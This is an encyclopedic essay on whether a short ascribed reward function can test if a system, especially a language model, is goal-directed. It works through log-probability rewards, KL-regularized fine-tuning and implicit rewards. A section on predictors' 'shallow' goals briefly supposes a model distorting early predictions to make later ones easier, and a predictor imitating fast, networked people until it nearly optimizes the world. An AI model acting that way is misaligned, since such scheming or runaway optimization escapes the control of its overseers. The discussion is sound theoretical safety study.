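# Simplicity of an Ascribed Reward Function as a Test of Goal-Directedness

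## Policies, rewards and the problem of trivial goals

The simplicity of an ascribed reward function is a proposed test for goal-directedness, which a system has when it steers events toward some outcome. The idea draws on artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from numerical scores, provides the usual way of representing a goal. It uses a reward function, a rule that gives a number to outcomes or actions, and assumes that the system acts to make the total large. The test is meant to address the problem that every system fits some reward function, whether or not it is goal-directed.

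A falling stone can be described as maximizing its closeness to the ground. A thermostat can be described as maximizing the agreement between the room's temperature and its setting, a chess program its chances of winning, and a text predictor the likelihood of its words under its own predictions. Most people accept the description of the chess program but resist the one of the stone, and it is hard to say what principle separates them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes this puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and points out how easy such descriptions are to construct. A broken thermostat whose output is always 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

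### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. "Move toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and away from it otherwise" is a complete policy for that mouse. A language model is a policy over text. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes such a model as outputting a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with additional machinery drawing from those probabilities to produce text. After "salt and", a model might put 0.7 on "pepper" and spread the remaining 0.3 over all other tokens.

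A reward function for the mouse could give +1 for obtaining the cheese and −1 for missing it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such numbers to the syntax of a language, since a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to a preference for some ways of behaving over others. They cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical result that a consistent set of preferences determines a utility function only up to rescaling and adding a constant. Giving 100 for obtaining the cheese and 40 for missing it therefore expresses the same goal as +1 and −1. To measure the length of a reward function, one has to find its shortest equivalent.

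A planner is the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The term comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), and it covers all of an agent's irrationality as well as its competence. With the +1/−1 cheese reward, a planner that always picks the best action produces a mouse that never goes the wrong way. A noisier planner chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a "rationality parameter" times the action's reward. When that parameter is log 2, about 0.69, the result is exactly the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time. An observer sees only the policy and has to guess both the reward and the planner.

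Developers train a base language model only to predict text, and they make a fine-tuned model by training it further on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. A fine-tuned assistant will usually answer the question "How long should I boil an egg?", but a base model may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

The KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the standard measure of how far apart two such policies are. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) · log₂[P(x)/Q(x)]. The divergence of the 80% mouse from a mouse that tosses a fair coin is 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits per move. This means that someone who records the first mouse's moves in a code designed for coin tosses wastes an average of 0.28 bits per move. For a mouse that never misses, the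 divergence from the coin-tossing mouse is 1 bit per move. The measure is not symmetric (swapping P and Q in the first example gives 0.32), so it matters which policy serves as the reference distribution from which the divergence is measured.

### Dewey's construction

There is a short proof that every system maximizes something. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) compares designs for very capable agents. It defines a "reward" as a signal that reaches the agent from outside, among its observations. An "observation-utility maximizer" instead has its own utility function, which scores whole histories of interaction. Dewey argued that powerful reward maximizers share a characteristic pattern of behavior. In a draft of the paper, he explained that he could not make the same argument about observation-utility maximizers because every agent is one.

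The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any agent A. At each step k it receives the history of its past actions and observations and returns an action, so A is simply a function from histories to actions.
2. Define a utility function U that equals 1 if every action in a history is the action A would have taken at that point, and 0 if even one action differs.
3. Consider a maximizer of U at its first step. If it takes A's action, a final score of 1 remains within reach. Any other action makes the final score 0, whatever happens later. It takes A's action.
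4. The same reasoning applies at the second step and at every later one, so the maximizer of U behaves exactly as A does.

The argument holds for any A, however the environment responds. Armstrong and Mindermann use a one-step version. Their reward R_π is 1 for doing what the policy π does in the current situation and 0 for anything else, so a planner that considers only the next action reproduces π. Both versions apply to deterministic behavior. A maximizer with a single best action never randomizes, so a randomized policy, such as a language model's, needs a somewhat different reward.

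Evaluating U requires first working out what A would do, so assigning a 1 to that choice and then picking the option with the highest number adds nothing to an explanation of A's behavior. The theorem still holds, however, and it implies that the statement "this system maximizes a utility function" rules out no behavior and therefore can't be evidence that the system has goals.

A second trivial reward gives every outcome a score of zero, which makes every policy optimal. Abel and colleagues trace this observation to the earliest papers on inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behavior. A useful test has to exclude both U, which contains the entire behavior, and the zero reward, which contains none of it.

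Reward functions can fit any single policy, but Abel and Ho review a result that they cannot express every *set* of acceptable policies, at least when the reward depends only on the current situation and action. For example, suppose a system faces two junctions in turn, and the acceptable policies are "left at both" and "right at both". A policy's total reward is the reward at the first junction plus the reward at the second. The combined total for the two acceptable policies includes each of the four possible rewards once, and so does the combined total for the two mixed policies, "left then right" and "right then left". The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the mixed ones. This limits what a designer can specify with a reward, but it does not help an observer who is studying one system with one policy.

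### Description length

The trivial reward U looks suspicious because it is as complicated as what it is supposed to explain. We can make this precise using description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. An object's K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a tiny K, since a one-line loop prints them. A million recorded coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because a program that prints them essentially has to contain the whole list.

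Conditional description length, written K(a | b), is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as input. Let b be a long novel and a the same novel with one character renamed. A program that outputs a without b must be about as long as for any other novel, but given b, a find-and-replace command of a few dozen characters is enough.

Both quantities depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language will run in another once someone prepends an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this constant can be arbitrarily large. They imagine a language rigged so that one favored planner and reward have the code "0" while all their rivals are enormously long, and they note that defining a "reasonable" language is a long-standing open problem. In practice, only big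 differences count. If translating between two languages takes a million bits, switching languages could reverse the order of a 2,000-bit reward and a 50,000-bit policy. A gap of ten billion bits would survive, since each length can change by at most a million bits and the gap by at most two million.

There is also no way to compute K exactly for every string. The obvious method is to run all programs from the shortest upward until one prints the object, but it gets stuck on programs that never halt, and no general procedure identifies those in advance. A short argument shows that no other method works either. Suppose a million-bit program could compute K for any string. With a few thousand more bits of instructions, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose K exceeds two million. The combined program would be little more than a million bits long, yet it would print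 a string that no program under two million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

Compression still gives an upper bound on K. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the original, so K is at most their combined length. K may be far smaller. For example, an ordinary compressor detects no pattern in the first million digits of π, but a short program generates them.

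### The simplicity test

Under the proposed test, an ascribed goal is non-trivial when the reward has a much shorter description than the behavior it explains. Formally, K(R) must be far below K(π), where R and a planner together reproduce the policy π. The planner's length should be added to the reward's, because otherwise the planner could encode the whole policy, as it does in one of the "degenerate pairs" that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

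Dewey's utility function and R_π both fail the test. A few extra lines turn a program for π into one for R_π, which runs π, compares its action with the one being scored, and outputs 1 or 0. A few extra lines also turn a program for R_π into one for π, which tries each action and keeps the one that scores 1. The two programs therefore differ in length by at most a small constant, so ascribing the reward does not shorten the description. The zero reward is as short as a reward can be, but it fails because it does not determine any of the policy's actions, so the planner or a separate list has to supply them all.

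The test also rules out some awkward simple cases. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a "cheese-craving stone" in place of the mouse. Since the stone cannot move, it does as well at reaching the cheese as it could. "Reach the cheese" is a short goal, but "stay put" is already a short description of the stone's behavior, so ascribing the goal compresses nothing. The same holds for the thermostat stuck at 20°. A working thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) observe in *Agents and Devices* that "if temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are comparably simple. Their clear example of goal-directedness is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing system, where a mechanical description consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal is to win at go.

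The go network does not play perfectly, as an ideal planner with the reward "win at go" would. Reproducing its actual moves therefore also requires describing its errors, which could take a great many bits. Writing a reward down is enough to show that it is short, but showing that a behavior has no short description requires ruling out every short program for it, which compressors cannot do. A large measured gap between the two lengths may mean that the system has a compact goal, or only that nobody has found the compact description of its behavior.

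Trivial rewards can also be excluded without requiring brevity. MacDermott and colleagues remark that any measure of goal-directedness must somehow exclude utility functions that "overfit" to a policy. They prefer to restrict which variables the utility may depend on, leaving out the system's own actions, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as the alternative. Abel and colleagues would add that the observer must choose between these restrictions, because behavior alone does not determine which goals are meaningful. That seems right, and the observer must also choose the programming language. However, observers using quite different languages will reach the same verdict when the difference in description length is much larger than the length of a program that translates between the languages.

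### Whether a system has a goal, and which

The questions of whether a system has a goal and what that goal is are easy to confuse, but one can have a much better answer than the other. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish their work from inverse reinforcement learning on this basis. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal a system is optimizing, while they ask to what extent the system can be seen as optimizing a goal at all. Methods for inferring a goal assume that one exists, so they will return a best-fitting reward for a stone as readily as for a mouse.

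A system that maximizes R behaves identically to one that minimizes −R, and the two descriptions differ in length by a few bits. An observer could thus be confident that some short reward accounts for a complicated behavior, yet be unable to use its length to choose between that reward and its opposite. Finer distinctions between goals raise a milder version of the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one would tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain margin. Description length gives a partial answer, because each added condition makes the description longer and is justified only if it helps predict behavior. If the margin never affects the player's observed behavior, the shorter goal is preferred by convention, since the matches are equally consistent with both.

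## The log-probability reward of a base language model

Dewey's utility function fits only agents that never randomize, but a reward can be constructed just as mechanically for language models, which do randomize. Let p(x) be the probability that a base model gives to the text x. The log-probability reward of x is log p(x), so more probable texts score higher. The model is an optimal policy for this reward, provided that the planner's objective also rewards randomness.

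### Why the model is optimal for this reward

The entropy of a policy q, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x), measures how random the policy is. It is zero if q always produces the same text and largest if all texts are equally likely. Many reinforcement learning methods maximize expected reward plus entropy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives two reasons for the entropy term: it encourages exploration, and it makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward instead of jumping from one action to another.

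With log p as the reward, the proof is short.

1. The expected reward of a policy q is Σ q(x) log p(x).
2. Adding the entropy gives Σ q(x) log p(x) − Σ q(x) log q(x), which equals −Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)].
3. This is minus the KL divergence of q from p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The total therefore reaches its maximum, zero, when q = p.

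Suppose a model has only three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log-probability rewards, using natural logarithms, are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61.

| Policy | Expected log p | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first output | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Choose all three equally often | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
| Sample from p | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |

Sampling from p has the highest sum. Without the entropy term, a policy's score is a weighted average of the three rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The best policy is then to choose the first output every time, which scores −0.69, compared with −1.03 for the model itself.

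For a real model, the optimum without the entropy term is the single most likely text, which may look nothing like the model's usual output. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads, and all heads almost never occurs.

Between these extremes, a planner can multiply the entropy by a weight α, which makes its optimum proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1/α. With α = 1/2, the first output's share in the example rises from 50% to 66%, and it approaches 100% as α approaches zero. The base model is the optimum only when α = 1.

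### Complexity makes the reward trivial

The planner "maximize expected reward plus entropy" is short and contains nothing specific to the model. All the information about the policy is in the reward, so the planner and reward form a degenerate pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Adding a line that takes the logarithm turns a program for p into a program for log p, and adding a line that takes the exponential turns it back. K(log p) and K(p) therefore differ by at most a small constant. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 112 billion bits, while the extra line might take a few hundred. The reward fails the simplicity test for the same reason as Dewey's utility function.

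Almost any reward can be rewritten as a log-probability, so the logarithm is not the problem. The forum writer johnswentworth (2021) shows how in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. We multiply a utility function u by a positive number, exponentiate the result for every outcome, and divide by the total so that the values sum to one. The logarithm of the resulting probability distribution is u, rescaled and shifted by a constant, which leaves the preferences that u expresses unchanged. With a multiplier of log 2, for example, the +1/−1 cheese reward becomes the log-probability reward of the 80% mouse.

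The construction needs the total to be finite. It always is when there are finitely many outcomes with finite utilities, as with texts of limited length. The total is not finite if utility grows with the number of paperclips and that number has no limit. When a reader raised this case, johnswentworth proposed leaving the distribution unnormalized and using it only to compare outcomes.

The post gives the example of a builder who turns piles of lumber into a house. A distribution that gives high probability to worlds containing a house can describe the builder's goal. Maximizing utility then means making the world likely under that distribution or, equivalently, giving the world a short description in a code designed for the distribution. A short program could define this distribution without listing any of the builder's actions. A base model's log-probability reward has the same form, but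 its distribution fully describes the model's own outputs, so the reward is as long as a complete description of the behavior.

### Rewards for single tokens

The reward also has a version for single tokens, since language models write one token at a time. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the text with that token added. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token. It then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

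A planner whose objective includes entropy uses the same formula. It assigns each action a soft Q-value, which is the immediate reward plus the value V of the next situation, where V includes both future reward and future entropy. It then chooses actions according to the softmax of these Q-values. With an entropy weight of 1, the V of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated Q-values.

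Since the formulas match, one can treat the logits as soft Q-values and work backward to a reward. The relation between rewards and values is the soft Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and its inverse is

r(situation, token) = Q(situation, token) − V(next situation).

Substituting log p(token) = Q(situation, token) − V(situation) gives an equivalent form:

r(situation, token) = log p(token) + V(situation) − V(next situation).

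Suppose V is 5 after "salt and", 4 after "salt and pepper", and 0 once the text has ended. If "pepper" has probability 0.7, its reward is log 0.7 + 5 − 4, or 0.64. If a full stop with probability 0.5 then ends the text, its reward is log 0.5 + 4 − 0, or 3.31. The intermediate value of 4 cancels out in the sum, so the total of 3.95 is the log-probability of the whole continuation (−1.05) plus the starting value of 5.

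If we add 2 to every logit after "salt and pepper", the model's behavior stays exactly the same, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. But the intermediate value rises to 6, the reward for "pepper" falls to −1.36, and the reward for the full stop rises to 5.31. The total is still 3.95. The reward for a single token therefore depends partly on an offset that nobody could detect from the model's output.

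Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any choice of values V, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and has those values. They explain this by counting the numbers involved. With n situations and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) because the probabilities in each situation must sum to one. The n numbers left free are the values V, and the differences in V that they add to the reward are called shaping terms. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that rewards are also unconstrained where the policy never goes. No choice of shaping terms makes the reward much shorter than the policy, since the same short planner computes the policy from any of the resulting rewards.

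The offset also matters when using logits to judge how well a text is going. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that the logits of a model fine-tuned on demonstrations equal the Q-values of its implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the situation. The term doesn't affect comparisons between possible next tokens, but to compare two situations, they had to assume that it usually varies less than the values do.

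### Endogenous rewards

Several groups have extracted rewards from logits and used them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call such a reward an "endogenous reward" and describe it as already latent in any model trained to predict the next token. Their central proof starts from an inverse reinforcement learning method that searches for the Q-values that best explain an expert's recorded choices. The method's objective can be rearranged into the likelihood of the recorded data. Next-token training maximizes the same likelihood, so the trained model's logits already serve as the Q-values that the method searches for.

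On RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward chose correctly 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four models trained specifically as judges scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no extra training scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward led on chat (84.7%), but it trailed the best trained judge in each subject by about five points on mathematics and six on code. On the pairs classed as hard, it scored 49.4%, about as well as guessing. The logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this ability a base model has.

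A second experiment changed the instructions given to the model before it judged. The reward agreed with the preferred answer on 76.9% of academic examples when the instructions were for an academic setting, but on only 30.4% of the same examples when they were for entertainment. This flexibility is useful to developers, but it also shows that the logits do not encode one fixed standard of quality.

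Li and colleagues then used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further with reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Most of the improvement came from Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and AMC (42.3 to 49.4), while the score on AIME 2024 rose by only 1.4 points.

A model can improve by maximizing a reward for which it is already optimal because that optimality depends on the entropy term. If the planner gave entropy its full weight, the optimum would be the original model and training would change nothing. The theorem that Li and colleagues offer in support of such training uses a planner with no entropy term, whose optimum is the most likely text for each prompt. Training of this kind shifts the model toward its most likely answers, which on mathematics problems are correct more often than its average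 answer. Li and colleagues point out that this works only once, because a new reward extracted from the improved model is one for which that model is already optimal.

Their theorem limits how far each model can fall short of the expert whose text it learned from. The limit grows with the square of the text's length for the original model, but only in proportion to the length for the retrained one. Because these are upper limits, the retrained model may not be better in a particular case. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the theory also makes a substantial assumption, that the training data consist of near-optimal demonstrations by an expert. Almost any mixture of web text is "optimal" under some reward, but that reward may have little to do with quality.

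Later work has also addressed this gap between likelihood and quality. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LC-ERD* that endogenous rewards favor what is statistically likely over what is logically true, which they call "mimetic bias". They sample several solutions to a problem, keep those that pass a check on the final result, and reward steps that agree with the remaining solutions. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. The check adds information about correctness that log p alone does not provide. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues similarly observe that confidence measures based on token probabilities are often miscalibrated, and look for signs of correctness in the model's internal activity instead.

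The usefulness of these rewards doesn't seem to make them less trivial. For example, Dewey's utility function for a chess grandmaster rewards only the grandmaster's own moves. A beginner trained on that reward would improve enormously because the grandmaster plays well, yet the reward is as trivial as any other copy of a policy. Similarly, log p is useful to the extent that the model's predictions contain knowledge about good answers, and the reward takes as many bits to write down as the model does.

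The gain from sharpening is consistent with a model that pursues correct answers noisily, but it does not establish that the model has this goal. The most common answer in a class of pupils is often better than the answer of a pupil picked at random, and this does not show that the class as a whole has a goal. Supporting a claim about goals would require a short reward, such as "give the correct answer", that accounts for much of the model's behavior.

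### Are a predictor's goals shallow?

Some writers accept that a base model has something like a utility function but argue that it is a harmless kind. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (porby, 2023) develops this argument most fully. A "simulator" here is a predictive model that can continue text in the manner of many characters. Its implied utility is broad and dense because it scores every output in every context. The utility is shallow because the right output satisfies it immediately, without the model needing to change anything in the outside world.

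The argument depends on how training assigns reward. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task has to learn intermediate steps that lead to the reward, and many different goals could produce those steps. A predictor is instead scored on every token. porby's later *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" considers a predictor that distorts an early prediction to make later ones easier. Training penalizes the distortion immediately because it makes the early prediction worse. Better predictions on later tokens don't offset that penalty, so training discourages such schemes from the start. Training that rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode would permit them.

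The *FAQ* defines a goal-agnostic system by two conditions. A random sample of its behavior must have a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimizer, and the system must not be accurately describable as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its utility function should concern only the mapping from inputs to outputs. To explain why broad training would produce such a system, porby imagines a predictor that learns from one chess player and one player of antichess, where players try to lose their pieces. Any preference about the board that carried over from one game to the other would cause bad predictions, so training would remove it. Because the data comes from millions of different authors, hardly any preference could persist in every context.

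One objection is that shallowness depends on how the observer writes the reward. Suppose the observer gives log p for the whole text as a single reward when the text is complete. The total is the same as before, so the same model is still optimal, but the planner now has to look ahead because all the reward comes at the end. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that every next-token model corresponds to a model that scores complete sequences, through a special case of the soft Bellman equation. Cao and colleagues remark that many methods of inferring rewards implicitly assume the agent is short-sighted, although the values could be anything.

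The choice of planner also matters. If a planner receives log p for each token and its objective includes the entropy term, every situation has a value of zero, so the planner can ignore the future. Without the entropy term, it can get a higher total reward by looking ahead. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while token B has probability 0.4 and leads to one certain ending. A planner that considers only the next token picks A, but the most likely complete text starts with B and has probability 0.4, compared with 0.06 for each text that starts with A.

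These results undercut any attempt to infer from a model's behavior that its utility function is shallow. They don't affect the argument about training, which concerns the internal mechanisms that training favors. Experiments would have to settle that question. In a footnote to the original post, porby concedes that one can construct a dense utility function for an agent with any goal. The *FAQ* therefore appeals to simplicity, and requires that a utility function over inputs and outputs be among the simplest descriptions of the system. For a base model, however, such a function is as long as the policy. Calling it the simplest available means that no shorter goal accounts for the model's behavior as a whole, which is also the result of the simplicity test.

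A more practical objection is that a predictor with no goals of its own can imitate people who have them. A commenter on the original post imagined a model imitating a committee of ten clever people who talk at 1,000 times normal speed and are connected to the internet. Such a system would come close to optimizing the world, even if the predictor itself had no goals. porby agreed, and called the predictor's lack of goals necessary but not sufficient for one path to safety.

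The disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary of the system. In the discussion below the *FAQ*, porby grants that a thermostat may count as goal-agnostic while "thermostat with temperature set to 72" does not. A base model and a base model with a fixed prompt differ in the same way, and they are different policies. Across all prompts, log p may be the best reward to ascribe to the model. But if the prompt is the record of a chess game between two strong players, "win the game" is a very short reward that predicts much about the moves that follow.

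## The reward implied by fine-tuning

A base model's log-probability reward takes as long to describe as the model itself, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already exists. Developers who train with a reward usually penalize the model for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes expected reward minus a number β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the base model.

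*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the penalty is needed because, like the entropy term, it stops the best policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. A model trained without it would keep producing the same text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

### The optimum of KL-regularized training

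For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability of output y, r(y) its reward, and q any candidate policy.

1. The objective is Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)].
2. Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into −β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally sum to one. Call their total Z, and let π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then equals β log Z − β · KL(q, π).
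4. Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q = π. The unique optimum is therefore π.

The tuned policy q is the base policy p times exp(r/β), renormalized, which is called an exponential tilt. If p is uniform over N outputs, the KL divergence of q from p is log N minus the entropy of q, so the planner that maximizes expected reward plus entropy is the special case in which the base policy is uniform.

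Suppose the base model gives three outputs the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only the third earns a reward, and β is 0.5.

| Output | Base | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

The tuned policy scores 0.41 on the objective, and the base model scores 0.20. A policy that always gives the third output also scores 0.20, to two decimal places, because the penalty cancels most of its reward.

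After training, the first output is still five-thirds as likely as the second. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that the log-odds between two outputs change by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds, whatever β is. But when β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

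*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Korbak and colleagues set out the formula for language models in 2022 and interpreted it as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior and the reward provides the evidence. Researchers began using the formula to infer a reward from a model in 2023.

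### Recovering the reward from two models

Taking logarithms of the formula for π and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/p(y)] + β log Z.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this inversion to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. The method assumes that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and β times the log-ratio can stand in for the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely.

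The implicit reward is β log[π(y)/p(y)]. In the example, it is −0.41 for the first two outputs and 0.59 for the third. Adding β log Z, which is 0.41, recovers the original rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The added term varies from prompt to prompt, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy. An observer can therefore choose whichever equivalent reward is shortest.

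The inversion works for any two models if the base model gives every output a positive probability. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any fine-tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio to the base, however it was trained. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore as uninformative as the existence of Dewey's utility function, and only a short reward could be evidence of goal-directedness.

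### What has to be short

In the example, the log-ratios take only two values, and the rule "1 for the third output, otherwise 0" reproduces them. The tuned model's own log-probabilities take three values (−1.52, −2.03 and −0.43) because they still reflect the base model's higher probability for the first output than for the second. If the example covered all possible texts instead of three outputs, describing the part inherited from the base model would take billions of bits.

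The tuned model as a whole need not be simpler than the base model. A program for the base model needs only the reward rule and a few lines that perform the tilt to become a program for the tuned model, so the tuned model's description is at most slightly longer. It might also be far shorter, since a model trained to answer "Hello" to everything has a tiny K, however complex its base was.

The claim about fine-tuning concerns K(r | p), the length of the shortest description of the reward given the base model. For the reward "1 if the answer to this multiplication problem is correct, otherwise 0", K(r | p) might be a few thousand bits, compared with 112 billion bits for a seven-billion-parameter model.

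Given the base model, a short program turns the reward into the tuned model by tilting, and another short program turns the tuned model into an equivalent reward by taking log-ratios. If we count β as part of the reward, K(r | p) and K(π | p) therefore differ by at most a small constant. So the reward takes far fewer bits to describe than the whole policy, but about as many as the change in the policy. An arbitrary change to all the weights could take as many bits as the model itself, so a small K(r | p) shows that fine-tuning made an unusually orderly change, but not whether that change amounts to a goal.

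Real log-ratios also never take exactly two values, because training leaves many small accidental differences, so a usable definition has to tolerate some error. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the conditional complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score given access to a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count toward its length.

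Their definition measures how easily a model can learn to do a task. This is close to the quantity needed here but not the same, because a short program might match a tuned model's score while giving quite different answers. To ascribe a short reward to a particular tuned model, we would tilt the base model by that reward and measure the KL divergence that remains between the result and the tuned model. In the three-output example, that divergence is zero. If most of the original divergence remained, the short reward would describe only a small part of what training did.

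### What may come free

If the base model doesn't count toward the reward's complexity, then arguably the distribution of human text, h, shouldn't either. Given h, the base model's log-probability reward is roughly log h, which "write as people write" describes completely. The description is even shorter if h is also the reference distribution. A perfect predictor of human text has π = h, so every log-ratio is zero, and so is its implicit reward. The tuned model's implicit reward is also zero if the tuned model itself is the reference.

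In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the procedure "tilt the base model by r" is a planner that contains the entire base model. The simplicity test normally counts the planner's length, so leaving the base model out of that count needs a justification.

One justification for using the base model as the reference is that it was finished before fine-tuning began. A degenerate planner is a copy of the behavior it is supposed to explain, but nobody could have copied the tuned behavior into a model that predates it. This argument rules out using the tuned model as its own reference, but it still allows human text as a reference, because that text existed before the base model did.

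Another possible objection is that h is not well defined. Anyone with a copy of a base model can run it to get the probability of any sentence, but nobody can look up a sentence's probability under "human text", and it is unclear whose writing should count. The training corpus, however, is a definite file. If training is exactly repeatable, a program containing the training code and a random seed will turn the corpus into the base model. That program is tiny next to 112 billion bits, so K(base model | corpus) is small too.

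It seems better to accept the result. A base model adds very little relative to human text, which agrees with the usual view of it as an imitator, but its reward relative to a uniform distribution is as long as the model. These statements are compatible because each describes the change from a different starting policy. Anyone who claims that a tuned model has a short reward must therefore name the reference distribution. In the example, the log-ratios take three values again if we measure the tuned policy against a uniform distribution instead of the base model.

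The choice of reference model can also hide a goal. Suppose developers train a base model only on the games of strong chess players, then fine-tune it to open with the queen's pawn. The implicit reward relative to that base model is for opening with the queen's pawn. It doesn't include winning, because the base model already played to win, even though winning explains far more of the fine-tuned model's moves.

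Some evidence suggests that log-ratios capture more than corrections to one particular base model. Mitchell and colleagues took the log-ratio between a small tuned model and its small base, and added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. Across three families of models, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that separates a small tuned model from a large one. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives places higher probability than dates but answers with the wrong city. The large base model gives high probability to the right city, but also to the year of birth. The combination answers with the right city. If the log-ratio consisted of thousands of corrections specific to the small model, it probably would not have transferred in this way, although a habit of style might transfer just as well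 as a goal.

### Prompts, filters and styles

Adding an instruction c to a prompt changes a model's behavior without any training, and this change also implies a reward. The instructed model is exactly optimal for the log-ratio log[p(y | c)/p(y)] when β = 1. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) identifies this quantity as the pointwise mutual information between the context and the output, which measures how much more likely each makes the other.

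This reward is longer than the instruction by at most a constant. "Answer in French" has 16 characters, or 128 bits in a standard encoding. With this instruction, a model has an extremely short reward relative to the same model without it, but most people would call answering in French a style, not a goal.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used such log-ratios as actual training rewards in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They train a model without a demonstration to behave more like the same model with a worked demonstration of the task in its prompt. On a benchmark where a model must choose the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. Prompts can thus make a model more competent at a task as well as change its style, and in both cases the log-ratio may have a short description.

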